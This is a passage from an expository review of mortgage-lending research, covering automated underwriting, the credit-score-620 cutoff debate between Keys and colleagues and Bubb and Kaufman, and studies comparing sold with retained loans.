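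The loans also came from one lender's affordable-housing program. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan note that subprime lenders at first showed little interest in Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter, though Feldman reported that Freddie Mac had a program for scoring subprime loans by late 1996. But the clearest evidence that software outperformed underwriters on mortgages comes from outside the subprime market, where lending later went most wrong.

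The contest also used a fixed set of loans, whereas a lender that adopts the software makes different loans. Loan Prospector accepted some borrowers with debt-to-income ratios as high as 72%, while manual guidelines typically capped the ratio at 36%. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured the effect by comparing early users of Loan Prospector with early users of Desktop Underwriter, who had also automated but were still applying the old rules. Lenders seem to have chosen between the systems according to which company they already sold loans to, so the two groups were otherwise fairly similar. After adopting Loan Prospector, lenders made about 10% more loans of over two and a half times the borrower's income. House prices rose by an extra 1.8% over three years in areas where early Loan Prospector users had a market share one standard deviation higher.

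Looser rules let people borrow more, which pushed up house prices, and rising prices make almost any loan look safer for a while. This complicates any claim that the software simply measured risk better. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also find that house prices in different places moved together more when their lenders used the same system. A mistake in a shared scorecard affects every lender that uses it, while individual underwriters' mistakes affect only their own files and need not all go in the same direction.

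### Randomized experiments since 2012

Later experiments avoid some of these problems by assigning applications or lenders at random. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large US company that buys subprime car loans from dealers. From the end of 2012, the company randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or to software that could make the whole decision. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

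The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the human underwriters' loans, earning about 29.1% of the money invested compared with 26.4%. The software charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, but its borrowers defaulted less often, at about 21.9% compared with 23.5%. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and the underwriters did worse on riskier and more complicated ones.

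Some of the gap came from how the company paid its underwriters. Several lenders bid for each loan, and the underwriters earned a monthly commission, so they gained by offering low rates to win loans. The company also required an exception and a higher rate for loans to high-risk borrowers that exceeded 125% of the car's value. Jansen and colleagues found that human-approved loans bunched just below that limit. For loans there, the software's lead in profit was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for the other loans in the analysis, and its default rate after three years was 8 points lower than the underwriters'.

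That bunching looks like a problem of effort or incentives, because the underwriters evidently knew where the threshold was and how to stay under it. A company could fix it by paying them differently. The software's smaller lead elsewhere could also reflect commissions, but it grew as default became harder to predict, which suggests that skill mattered too. Random assignment can't separate the effects of incentives and skill, since the software differed from the underwriters in both.

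The data also leave out rejected applications and lost bids. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in an earlier draft, *Human vs. Machine*, had to estimate the future profit on loans that borrowers were still repaying. Those loans date from 2013 to mid-2019, another period without a severe recession.

An experiment in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) produced results more favorable to human judgment. It involved 428 suppliers that sold to other businesses on credit and subscribed to a platform whose model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider that let them adjust the limit to reflect their "expertise and private information". Departures from the recommended limits grew by 18% more in this group than among the other suppliers.

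Suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid more promptly and had better credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For all other customers, the model did as well on its own. When suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks, perhaps deliberately, since they also won more orders. Costello and colleagues warn that their experiment was short and was not designed as a contest between machine and human. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

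The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether people help with hard cases, but a distinction in *Mortgage Scoring and the Myth of Overrides*, an article the economist Stanley Longhofer wrote for the Boston Fed, removes most of the conflict. Longhofer separated marginal files, which have several ordinary strengths and weaknesses to weigh against each other, from irregular files, which contain something too rare for a model to have learned from, such as missed payments during an illness from which the borrower has since recovered. He expected software to do better on marginal files but thought people would always be needed for irregular ones. The car loans were mostly marginal, while a firm with no public records is irregular almost by definition.

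Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, and less when their incentives conflicted with the company's. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's advice.

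### Which judgment could erode

If software eroded human judgment before 2008, it did so in some task other than weighing recorded facts. Underwriters called that weighing an art, but their judgments predicted almost nothing on Freddie Mac's loans, so there was little skill to lose. Replacing underwriters with a scorecard for this task probably improved lending decisions, at least while house prices held up.

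Underwriters could still have become worse at handling irregular files, which takes practice. On the loans used to test Loan Prospector against human underwriters, the 1995 version left 55% to humans and the 2000 version left less than 13%. Lenders also had financial reasons to limit human review. Gates, Waldron and Zorn quote a Bank of America executive who complained of "many manual processes eating around profitability" when lenders didn't use the software as widely as possible. Longhofer worried that lenders would be reluctant to approve loans the software had doubted, because the review took effort and investors might refuse to buy the loans. Underwriters at such a lender would get less practice, and their opinions would count for less.

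Underwriting also involves checking that the facts are true, which Freddie Mac's contest didn't test. A small error in one figure can change a scorecard's result. Loan C passed the worksheet with exactly 15 units, the limit. Its debt-to-income ratio of 50.5% added 18 units, and the other entries lowered the total by 3. If the borrower had slightly exaggerated her income, and a correct ratio would have been a little higher, that entry should have been 30 and the total 27, a clear refusal.

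Lenders nevertheless cut back on some of these checks because they trusted the scores. According to *Mortgage industry's need for speed played big role in crisis*, an opinion piece in American Banker, they began to reserve full appraisals for loans that the software scored as riskier, while better-scoring loans could get streamlined ones. But the score depends partly on the loan-to-value ratio, and so on the appraisal. An inflated house value could therefore improve a loan's score and reduce the chance that anyone looked closely at the house.

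Phoning an employer or sending an appraiser takes time and money more than skill, so a decline in such checks would mostly be a decline in effort. It would show up in loan records as more defaults among borrowers with the same recorded figures.

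## The natural experiment at a credit score of 620

Defaults can rise among borrowers with the same recorded figures for reasons other than careless lending, such as falling house prices. A better test compares two groups of almost identical borrowers who applied at the same time, one of which lenders had less reason to check. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) argued in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* that the subprime market had accidentally created such groups just below and just above a FICO score of 620. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2010, and economists have debated it since it began to circulate.

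### Borrowers at 619 and 621

A borrower who scores 621 is almost the same credit risk as one who scores 619, and if anything slightly safer. But Keys and colleagues argued that investors in subprime securities avoided scores below 620, a rule of thumb taken from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so a lender could expect to sell the 621 loan more easily. In the soft-information model, a lender gains less from checking a loan it expects to sell, so it would check the 619 applicant more carefully. If borrowers just above 620 then defaulted more often than those just below, weaker checking would be the obvious explanation.

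Economists call this a regression-discontinuity design. The researcher fits one smooth curve to the outcomes below the cutoff and another to the outcomes above it, then measures the gap between the curves at the cutoff. Keys and colleagues estimated

Y = α + βT + θf(s) + δT·f(s) + ε

where Y is the number of loans or the default rate at each score, s is the score's distance from 620, T is 1 at 620 and above and 0 below, and f is a flexible curve. At the cutoff the curve terms drop out, which leaves β as the size of the jump. It applies only to borrowers near 620 and reveals nothing about lending at 550 or 700.

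For β to measure the effect of easier loan sales, borrowers just above and just below 620 have to be alike, the chance of selling a loan has to jump at 620, and nothing else that affects lenders' checks can change there. Keys and colleagues had good evidence that the borrowers were alike. The number of Americans at each score changes smoothly through 620, and Fair Isaac says that deliberately raising a score takes three to six months.

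Their main data covered more than a million securitized subprime home-purchase loans made between 2001 and 2006. On average, there were about twice as many low-documentation loans just above 620 as just below it. The researchers repeated the estimate at each of the other scores, and the jump at 620 was an extreme outlier. Interest rates and loan-to-value ratios barely changed at the cutoff.

Borrowers with higher credit scores should default less often, but Keys and colleagues found the reverse around 620. Holding the other recorded figures constant, low-documentation borrowers who scored 620 to 624 were 10% to 25% more likely to default than those who scored 615 to 619. The gap was 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average default rate of about 5%. It opened about four months after the loans were made, just after the usual three-month period in which a lender had to take back a loan that defaulted.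 The gap also grew during the boom, reaching an estimated 4.4 percentage points on an average rate of 15.5% for loans made in 2006.

The result disappeared for loans with full documentation. Lenders used a cutoff of 600 for these loans, and about twice as many securitized loans lay just above it as just below, but default rates were about the same on both sides. Keys and colleagues concluded that a loan officer's soft information added little once borrowers had documented their income and assets.

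"Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?" also considers whether lenders checked everyone equally and then kept the good loans. Independent mortgage companies had little scope to do this because they had little money to hold loans. Among their low-documentation loans, those just below 620 were still about 15% less likely to default after a year than those just above it.

### Whose rule was it?

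Keys and colleagues' main data contained only securitized loans, so they used the number of those loans on each side of 620 to infer that loans above it were easier to sell. They examined a second dataset that included loans lenders had kept, and found that sold and kept loans near 620 performed alike. But they did not report whether the share of loans sold jumped at 620. Suppose 1,000 people apply on each side of the cutoff, and a lender makes 100 loans below it and sells 90, then makes 200 above it and sells 180. The lender sells twice as many loans above the cutoff, but it keeps one in ten on both sides and so has the same reason to be careful.

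In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, first circulated in 2009, Bubb and Kaufman argued that lenders themselves used 620 as a threshold in screening borrowers because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told them to. In a July 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked lenders for the most detailed reviews below 620 and "comprehensive" ones between 620 and 660. It told them to treat a score below 620 as a strong sign that the borrower was not willing enough to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance. Neither company refused to buy loans below 620, and Fannie Mae told lenders that it set no minimum score. The guidance covered how closely to review applications, and lenders who sold to the two companies were contractually required to follow it.

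The cutoff then spread through software. Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter calculated risk as a smooth function of the credit score, but Bubb and Kaufman report that the programs also had overriding rules for certain categories, including scores below 620. The programs were therefore more likely to refer a borrower at 619 than one at 620 to a human underwriter. Some lenders also used the programs for loans they sold to private securitizers, who often required them to.

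Keys and colleagues quoted the website of Advantage Mortgage, a subprime lender, which required a second review of every loan with a score below 620. They took this as a sign that lenders were more careful with loans that were harder to sell. But a lender that had copied the policy from Freddie Mac's letter would have had the same requirement.

### Why a careful lender would use a cutoff

It seems odd for anyone to treat 619 and 620 differently when risk changes so little between them. Bubb and Kaufman explain it with a model in which a check has a fixed cost. A fraction x of the borrowers with a given score will repay, and the rest will default and pay nothing. For a cost c per dollar lent, the lender can investigate an applicant and catch a future defaulter with probability s. Investigating saves (1 − x)s per dollar on average, so it is worthwhile only if

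x < 1 − c/s

Suppose a lender makes $100,000 loans that pay back $110,000 if they succeed, and a check costs $1,000 and catches half of future defaulters. Then c is 0.01, s is 0.5 and the cutoff is 98%. The lender refuses everyone whose chance of repaying is below 85%, because such loans lose money even after a check. It checks everyone between 85% and 98%, and approves everyone above 98% without a check. About 2% of loans just above the cutoff default, compared with about 1% just below it, where the check removes half of the defaulters. The default rate therefore doubles at the cutoff, even though this lender never sells a loan.

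In practice the right cutoff would vary with the rest of the application, and Bubb and Kaufman regard 620 as a useful but imperfect rule of thumb. Their model requires only a check that comes in fixed amounts, such as an interview or a manual review.

The model also suggests that even if the share of loans sold did jump at 620, a change in how closely lenders check borrowers could have caused the jump, rather than the reverse. A lender that has investigated borrowers below 620 knows more about them than a buyer does, so buyers may be wary of those loans.

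### Loans that lenders kept as well as loans they sold

Bubb and Kaufman tested their account on records from mortgage servicers, the firms that collect payments. The records covered over half of outstanding US mortgages and included loans that lenders had kept. The table gives their estimates at 620, with the jumps in loan numbers converted to percentages. Conforming loans are small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, and jumbo loans are larger. The documentation groups overlap with these two. A default means the borrower fell at least 61 days behind within 36 months, or within 18 months for the 2008–2009 loans.

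| Loans | Extra loans just above 620 | Default rate just below 620 | Change in default rate (points) | Share sold just below 620 | Change in share sold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming, 2003–2007 | 36% | 23.2% | +3.3 | 93.5% | −0.6 |
| Jumbo, 2003–2007 | 84% | 31.2% | +3.4 | 80.7% | +2.0 |
| Low-documentation, 2003–2007 | 54% | 22.4% | +7.9 | 91.7% | −0.9 |
| Full-documentation, 2003–2007 | 34% | 25.2% | +0.9 | 93.4% | −0.4 |
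| All, 2008–2009 | 45% | 13.4% | +0.7 | 97.4% | +0.2 |

In the conforming sample of nearly 13 million loans, lenders made many more loans just above 620 than just below it, and the borrowers just above defaulted more often, but lenders were no more likely to sell their loans and, if anything, were slightly less likely to. The pattern was similar at 660, the other cutoff in Freddie Mac's letter. Lenders also still made far more loans just above 620 in 2008–2009, when private securitization had almost stopped, which is hard to explain if the cutoff was a rule of private securitizers.

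Bubb and Kaufman also applied the earlier method to the loans lenders had kept. Lenders kept about 41% more loans just above 620 than just below it, and the default rate on those above was 6.5 percentage points higher. Someone who looked only at kept loans could conclude that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

Part of the 7.9-point jump in defaults among low-documentation loans at 620 probably comes from borrowers moving between the documentation groups, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that soft information matters most when paperwork is thin. Asking for paperwork is itself a form of checking, and the share of low-documentation loans rises at 620. Bubb and Kaufman suspect that riskier borrowers who would have had to document their income at 619 could avoid it at 620. Just below the cutoff, 22% of low-documentation loans defaulted, compared with 25% of full-documentation loans.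 Just above it, the figures were 30% and 26%. The 3.3-point jump for all conforming loans is therefore a better measure of the effect of checking.

### The reply

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* with data on both sold and kept loans. They maintained that securitization had affected screening, but only for low-documentation subprime loans, through the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. They made their case in more detail in an unpublished 2010 response, which Bubb and Kaufman (2011) answered point by point in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*. The figures below from the 2010 response are as Bubb and Kaufman report them.

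The main objection was that the conforming sample mixed two markets. If only private securitizers cared about 620, a jump in their purchases would be hard to see among the many loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought. When Keys and colleagues separated the markets, they found that the share of low-documentation loans sold in the private market rose from about 72% by 5.4 percentage points at 620, and the default rate rose from about 35% by 7.1 percentage points.

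Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets were not separate. In their conforming sample, 18% of loans belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to a private securitizer at another. The two companies held 56% of the loans with scores between 600 and 619 six months after they were made. Among loans the companies bought, the default rate still jumped by 3.2 points at 620. Keys and colleagues had reported no such jump. Bubb and Kaufman could not reproduce that result, and say they asked for the code but did not receive it.

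The jump in sales was also not very large. In the soft-information model, the saving from a check is proportional to the share of loans the lender expects to keep. By the reply's own estimate, that share fell from about 28% to about 23%, which made a check worth roughly a fifth less. This could stop only those lenders for which checks had barely been worthwhile. At a single lender described in the reply, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points from over 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points from about 12%. Bubb and Kaufman found it implausible that such a small change in sales had such a large effect, and their doubt seems justified.

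The time it takes to sell a loan matters because a borrower may fall behind while the lender still owns it. Keys and colleagues first reported that low-documentation loans above 620 sold 1.9 months sooner than those below, and later corrected this to 1.1 months. Bubb and Kaufman estimated 0.6 months. For jumbo loans, they found a gap of about 0.7 months. Only 0.63% of the loans defaulted during that gap, while 31.2% eventually did.

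Bubb and Kaufman also traced the jump in loan numbers at 620 over time. It was only about 6% in 1997–2000, grew through the boom and was largest in 2009–2010, after private securitizers' share of the mortgage market had fallen from its 2006 peak of 39% to almost nothing.

### Georgia and New Jersey

The best evidence for the original interpretation comes from two states that briefly made loans harder to sell. Georgia's Fair Lending Act, which took effect in October 2002, made buyers of a loan liable for the lender's violations, and rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools containing Georgia loans. Georgia weakened the law within months. New Jersey passed a similar law and later amended it too.

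Keys and colleagues found that the jump in the number of securitized low-documentation loans at 620 shrank by about 95% while the laws were in force and returned soon after they were amended. Borrowers just above 620 also defaulted less often, relative to those just below, while the laws were in force than before or after. If lenders used 620 only out of habit, it is unclear why a change in the market for selling loans should have affected the jump.

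The detailed results fit less well. Default rates above and below 620 were about equal when the laws were not in force, and lower above 620 when they were. If easier sales caused careless lending, borrowers above 620 should have defaulted more often than those below without the laws, and about equally often with them. The change went in the direction Keys and colleagues expected, but the gap they were trying to explain did not appear in these two states even in normal times.

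Besides discouraging loan sales, the laws restricted lending itself. Georgia banned certain high-cost loans unless the borrower had received counseling and the lender reasonably believed that the borrower could pay. Such a law directly forces lenders to check borrowers' finances, and Bubb and Kaufman expected it to have more effect above 620, where there were more bad loans to prevent.

They also compared each state with its neighbors and found that the share of loans sold rose under the laws, by at most half a percentage point. This test covers all kinds of mortgages, so it could miss a change confined to subprime loans. A lender that couldn't sell a Georgia subprime loan might also have declined to make it, which would leave the share sold unchanged.

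### How much of the result holds up

The same problem affects the share of loans sold at 620. An independent mortgage company that can't afford to hold loans will make only those it can sell. If buyers want twice as many loans above 620 as below, the company makes twice as many there and still sells nearly all of them. Easier sales would then raise the number of loans, as Keys and colleagues assumed, but not the share sold. But a larger number of loans would not prove that the company became careless. Bubb and Kaufman point out that when buyers want more loans, lenders accept weaker applicants, so the extra borrowers are riskier even if lenders check every applicant carefully. Keys and colleagues reply that easier funding of riskier borrowers should have made interest rates more varied above 620 than below, but the rates they saw had almost the same distribution on both sides.

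For most mortgages, the 620 cutoff provides no evidence that selling loans weakened screening, because lenders screened differently above and below it for reasons that had little to do with sales. For low-documentation loans sold to private securitizers, easier sales may have contributed to the difference, but the lenders making these loans had also received Freddie Mac's letter and often used software with the cutoff built in. The design can't separate these influences, so the 10% to 25% gap is not an estimate of the effect of securitization.

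This also doesn't show that securitization left underwriting unharmed. Lenders sold more than 90% of conforming loans on both sides of 620. If selling had made them careless everywhere, the two groups would look equally bad and a comparison at the cutoff would not reveal it. Bubb and Kaufman call the effect of securitization on underwriting an open question. Answering it requires comparing loans that lenders sold with loans they kept.

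Both sides agree that lenders checked less carefully above 620 and that more borrowers defaulted as a result, which is evidence that the checks worked. In the conforming sample, lenders made about 136 loans just above 620 for every 100 just below. About 36 of the 136 borrowers defaulted, compared with about 23 of the 100. If 100 of the loans above the cutoff were like those below it, then 13 of the extra 36 borrowers defaulted. By checking more closely below 620, lenders therefore seem to have turned away a group with a default rate of about 36%, compared with 23% for the people they accepted. Of the 36 people in that group, 23 would not have defaulted in the first three years.

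That is a better record than human underwriters had in Freddie Mac's contest, where their opinions predicted almost nothing. One likely reason is that the contest's underwriters reviewed existing files, while an underwriter with a referred loan could gather new information. According to Bubb and Kaufman, the underwriter could look into an applicant's cash reserves, unusual sources of income and the reasons for a recent missed payment, or interview the applicant. The benefit may have come from gathering more information rather than from any special skill at weighing it.

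The cutoff is also one of the few places where we can separate lenders' effort from their skill. The same lenders handled borrowers at 619 and 621 in the same months, presumably with the same staff, so a difference in their checks reflects how much work they did on each file. Bubb and Kaufman see the 620 rule as a success for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because it shows that large buyers could direct how lenders checked borrowers. But the rule also let lenders do less checking above 620 while it sent underwriters to the files below.

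Bubb and Kaufman estimate that borrowers above the cutoff, whose loans received fewer checks, paid interest rates only 0.063 percentage points higher, or about $126 a year on a $200,000 loan. Their default rate was 3.3 percentage points higher. At the loss of 37 cents per dollar of defaulted debt assumed for the New Century pool, the extra loss would be about $2,400 a loan if every default ended in a loss, and $1,200 if half did. The higher rate brought in less than $400 over three years. Lenders may have set it when house prices were rising and they expected few defaults to cause losses, but it did not compensate whoever held or guaranteed these loans for the missing checks.

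## Loan records: sold against retained loans, and misreported facts

Economists have compared loans that lenders sold with loans they kept to find out whether selling loans made lenders careless in general, and not only near a credit-score cutoff. If a lender checks less when it expects to sell, the loans it sells should default more often than kept loans with the same recorded figures. Some studies find that they did, and others find that sold loans did better. Much of the conflict disappears once we account for who decided which loans were sold. A harder problem is that these comparisons rely on the figures in the loan files, and some of those figures were false.

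### Banks still holding loans they had meant to sell

Purnanandam (2010), in *Originate-to-Distribute Model and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, compared banks rather than individual loans. From the third quarter of 2006, commercial banks that sold many mortgages had to report how much they lent each quarter in mortgages they intended to sell. He divided this amount by the mortgages already on the bank's books and averaged the result over the three quarters to March 2007. In late 2006 the average was just under 30%.

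In mid-2007 buyers withdrew from the mortgage market. Selling a loan could take two or three quarters, so many banks were left holding loans they had made to sell. If these banks had lent carelessly, their mortgages should have gone bad faster than those of banks that lent to hold. The third of banks that had lent most for resale and the third that had lent least wrote off similar shares of their mortgages in 2006. By early 2008 the write-off rate had risen fivefold in the first group and two- to threefold in the second.

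Purnanandam then estimated

default = μ + β₁·after + β₂·(after × resale) + controls

where default is the share of a bank's mortgages that are behind on payments, μ is a constant for each bank, after is 1 from the second quarter of 2007, and resale is the bank's earlier lending for resale. The coefficient β₂ measures how much more defaults rose at banks that had lent more for resale. An increase of one standard deviation in resale lending went with a default rate about 11% higher, relative to the average.

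To check whether banks that lent for resale simply served riskier borrowers, he paired 180 of them with banks of similar size that lent in the same state and did less resale lending. The paired banks' borrowers also had to have average incomes and average loan-to-income ratios within 50% of each other. The effect was larger among these pairs, at 0.45 percentage points, or about a third of the typical default rate. It was still 0.38 points when he also matched banks on the interest rates they charged high-risk borrowers. If the resale banks had noticed extra risk and charged for it, matching on rates should have removed the gap.

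He also found that, after adjusting for recorded differences between borrowers, the standard deviation of loan rates was 17% to 28% lower at banks that did more resale lending. The soft-information model predicts this convergence when a lender stops checking. Rates would also converge at a bank that copied them from a buyer's price list, but such a bank has also stopped using its own opinion of the borrower.

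The loan data had no credit scores, and a 50% margin allowed fairly different borrowers to count as a match, which weakens the link between defaults and careless checking. The more serious problem is that he matched banks on the loans they made in 2006 but measured defaults on everything they held. A bank that makes resale loans worth 30% of its book each quarter, and then can't sell any for a quarter, ends up with about 23% of its book in loans from that quarter. Loans from 2006 and 2007 went bad at unusually high rates whoever made them, so part of the gap in defaults may reflect when the loans were made. Buyers may also have taken the better loans before the market closed and left the bank with the rest.

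### Why sold loans can look better

Buyers' choices can reverse the result of a simple comparison between sold and retained loans. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans that are easy to sell and 1,000 that are hard to sell. It checks the easy ones less, so 160 of them go bad, compared with 100 of the hard ones. Buyers refuse loans whose borrowers miss payments almost immediately, which rules out 60 easy loans and 40 hard ones. They take all the other easy loans but only half of the other hard ones, chosen at random.

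| | Loans sold | Bad loans among them | Loans kept | Bad loans among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to sell | 940 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Hard to sell | 480 | 30 | 520 | 70 |
| Total | 1,420 | 130 (9%) | 580 | 130 (22%) |

The loans the lender kept are more than twice as likely to be bad as the loans it sold, even though it was careless specifically with the loans it expected to sell. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that selling loans improves them.

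*Securitization and Loan Performance* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) found both parts of this pattern at one large national mortgage bank, using full records of all 721,767 loans the bank funded between January 2004 and February 2008. Brokers brought in 90% of the loans, 71% were low-documentation, and the bank sold 89% of them. By January 2009, 28.7% had fallen at least 60 days behind.

Jiang and colleagues used credit-score cutoffs to estimate how expecting to sell a loan affected delinquency. The bank was more likely to sell loans with scores just above 620, and 46.8% of borrowers at 620 became delinquent, compared with 41.2% at 619. This comparison has the usual weaknesses of evidence from that cutoff. The bank made 6,213 loans at 620 and only 529 at 619, and the loans above the line were more often interest-only or low-documentation, probably because some of its products required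 a score of 620. After adjusting for the recorded differences, Jiang and colleagues still estimated a jump in delinquency of 4.5 percentage points.

The comparison of loans the bank actually sold with those it kept went the other way.

| Who took the application, and documentation | Delinquency rate of sold loans | Delinquency rate of kept loans |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, full documentation | 13.7% | 10.2% |
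| Bank, low documentation | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Broker, full documentation | 23.2% | 27.2% |
| Broker, low documentation | 31.7% | 39.0% |
| All loans | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The loans the bank kept did better than the ones it sold only where its own staff had dealt with a fully documented borrower. We would expect loan officers to have soft information about these borrowers and to use it in deciding which loans to keep. But the advantage disappeared once Jiang and colleagues controlled for the loans' recorded characteristics, so it is weak evidence that staff could still pick good borrowers.

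To make that adjustment, they estimated two equations together. One predicts delinquency from what the bank knew when it made the loan, and the other predicts sale from what buyers could see. ρ is the correlation between the parts the two equations leave unexplained. If the bank used private knowledge to sell its worst loans, ρ would be positive, because the loans it sold would go bad more often than expected from their records. If buyers knew more than the bank had known, ρ would be negative. It was negative in all four groups, about −0.1 for loans from brokers and −0.04 for loans the bank took directly.

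A distant buyer could know more than the lender because sales to private buyers took 60 days on average, and sometimes twice as long, while the bank had to commit to the loan on the first day. In the meantime, some borrowers missed payments, and buyers could return the loans that failed soonest. About 5% of loans went delinquent within six months, and these accounted for over half of the buyers' advantage. Changes in local house prices accounted for the rest. When prices in an area fell by 10 percentage points in the six months after a bank made a loan, the bank was about 5 percentage points less likely to sell the loan. Once Jiang and colleagues included these price changes, ρ was indistinguishable from zero.

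The market's sudden closure explains only part of the pattern. The negative correlation was even stronger among broker loans made before June 2007, when lenders could still sell freely.

The buyers picked loans using information that arrived after the lending decision, and the bank had almost no private information to use against them. Jiang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that automated approval may be one reason the bank knew so little, because it left little room for soft information, especially on loans from brokers. Fast growth through brokers could explain the same result, since the bank's staff may never have met these borrowers.

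Jiang and colleagues conclude that the bank's carelessness hurt it more than it hurt the buyers. That is true per loan, but buyers still ended up with about seven of every eight delinquent loans because the bank sold so many. The researchers had no data on sale prices, but bank officials told them that the bank had not cut prices aggressively to sell loans, so buyers probably got little compensation for the ones that went bad.

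### The wider market

A bank that grew by 50% a year is not a typical lender. *Securitization and Mortgage Default* (Elul, 2015) used a database covering about 70% of US mortgages made in 2005 and 2006 and followed borrowers until April 2009. Elul compared loans with similar credit scores, down payments, interest rates and local economic conditions, and counted a default when a borrower first fell 60 days behind.

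His clearest result concerns prime loans, those to borrowers with good credit, which made up about 80% of lending in those years. Prime adjustable-rate loans in private securities defaulted at a rate about 30% higher than similar loans outside them. The gap was smaller for fixed-rate loans, and both gaps opened late. In 2005 and 2006, privately securitized prime loans with fixed rates did better than similar loans outside private securities. Those with adjustable rates did only slightly worse, so anyone checking on sold loans during the boom would have seen little wrong with them.

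Subprime loans at first seemed to show the reverse, with sold loans defaulting less. Elul traced this to the same early failures that Jiang and colleagues found. Among conforming subprime adjustable-rate loans, nearly 34% of those lenders still held after six months had already missed a payment, compared with 20% of those in private securities. When he excluded every loan with a missed payment in its first six months, sold subprime loans no longer defaulted less, and the sold conforming adjustable-rate loans defaulted more.

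Leaving out these early failures, though, removes some of the worst lending from the comparison. A careful check should catch a borrower who can't make even the first few payments. If lenders meant to sell those loans, the failures should count as evidence against selling, but no record shows what the lenders intended. Counting the loans as kept makes the sold group look better than it should.

The gap may arise because lenders checked less, or because they checked as usual and sold the loans they liked least. Elul favors the second explanation, although his records can't distinguish the two. If lenders were using soft information to choose which loans to sell, low-documentation loans should show the largest gap, because they leave the most information unrecorded. Among the groups he examined, he found this only in the same conforming subprime adjustable-rate loans.

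Krainer and Laderman (2011), in *Mortgage Loan Securitization and Relative Loan Performance*, tried to separate these explanations using interest rates. They studied 1.6 million loans made in California between 2000 and 2007. Privately securitized adjustable-rate loans defaulted more often than similar loans that lenders kept, but fixed-rate loans did not. According to Elul, the sold adjustable-rate loans were 13% to 16% more likely to default in the version published in 2014. Yet borrowers paid lower interest rates on them than on the kept ones.

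Krainer and Laderman argue that a lender that knew a loan was unusually risky, and that might fail to sell it, would have charged more. They conclude that lenders were neither knowingly passing on bad loans nor checking loans less. The first conclusion is persuasive, but the second is less so because a lender that skips the check doesn't know which borrowers to charge more. It might raise rates for the whole group, but it has little reason to if it expects to sell about nine loans in ten.

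They also stress that the effect of being sold is small compared with other causes of default. In their estimates, the default rate rises by about 30% when the debt increases by ten percentage points relative to the house's current value. Falling house prices raise this ratio without new borrowing. A loan at 80% of the house's value reaches 90% when the price falls by 11%, so a modest fall in prices mattered about twice as much as whether the lender had sold the loan.

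Sold loans did not always do worse than the ones lenders kept. Elul cites a study by Brent Ambrose and colleagues of one lender's loans from 1995 to 1997, before the boom, in which the sold loans defaulted less than the kept ones. In his own data, the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought or guaranteed did slightly better than the ones lenders kept, perhaps because those companies set the rules for what they would accept. The bad results are concentrated in private securities from the boom years, so the buyer's rules and the state of the market matter as well as whether a loan was sold.

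### Stakes that lenders kept

These comparisons assume that lenders kept no stake in the loans they sold. Elul notes the economist Gary Gorton's objection that issuers often stayed exposed to the loans they securitized. They continued to collect payments on them, and some held senior tranches of CDOs built from them. If these stakes made lenders more careful, sold loans would have been worse without them, and the measured gap understates the effect of selling a loan and keeping no stake in it.

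How much a lender's stake encourages care depends on where the stake's losses begin. In the earlier example, a $100 million pool loses 6% with careful checking and 10% without it. A lender that kept the whole AAA tranche would lose nothing in either case, because that tranche is safe until losses exceed 20.65%. A lender that kept only the unrated $1.4 million at the bottom would lose all of it in both cases, so neither stake would give the lender a reason to check. A lender that kept 5% of every tranche, as a US Treasury report proposed after the crisis, would lose an extra $200,000 by not checking. That incentive is real but weak, since investors would bear the other $3.8 million of the extra loss.

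Purnanandam examines a different kind of stake, the bank's own capital. Resale lending was associated with much higher defaults at thinly capitalized banks, whose shareholders had less to lose, than at well-capitalized banks. This is evidence against the theory that banks sold loans only to make room for more good ones. If that were true, thinly capitalized banks, which gained most from the extra room, should have sold loans at least as good as anyone else's. The effect was also weaker at banks that relied more on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time. But banks choose how much capital to hold and how to fund themselves. A cautious manager may prefer both plenty of capital and careful lending, in which case the capital itself would explain little of the difference in defaults.

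### Incomes that rose with house prices

The comparisons so far hold recorded figures constant. If borrowers or brokers falsified more of the figures on sold loans, sold and retained loans with the same recorded figures actually differed.

Income was the easiest figure to inflate on a low-documentation loan. Robert Avery and colleagues, cited by Foote and colleagues, compared the incomes on mortgage records with those in a Census Bureau survey of homeowners who had a mortgage and had recently moved. In 2005 and 2006, average incomes in California, Hawaii, Massachusetts, Nevada and New York were up to 30% higher on the mortgage records than in the survey. They were no more than 10% higher in 2000, 2009 and 2010.

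Lying would explain this gap, but so would the way lenders document income. A lender often documents only as much income as the loan requires. Suppose a couple earns $80,000 from one job and $20,000 from another. If they buy a cheap house, the lender may record only the $80,000. If the same house costs more a few years later, the lender needs to document both incomes, and the couple's recorded income rises by a quarter without anyone lying. Foote and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the gap comes from extra documentation and how much from fraud.

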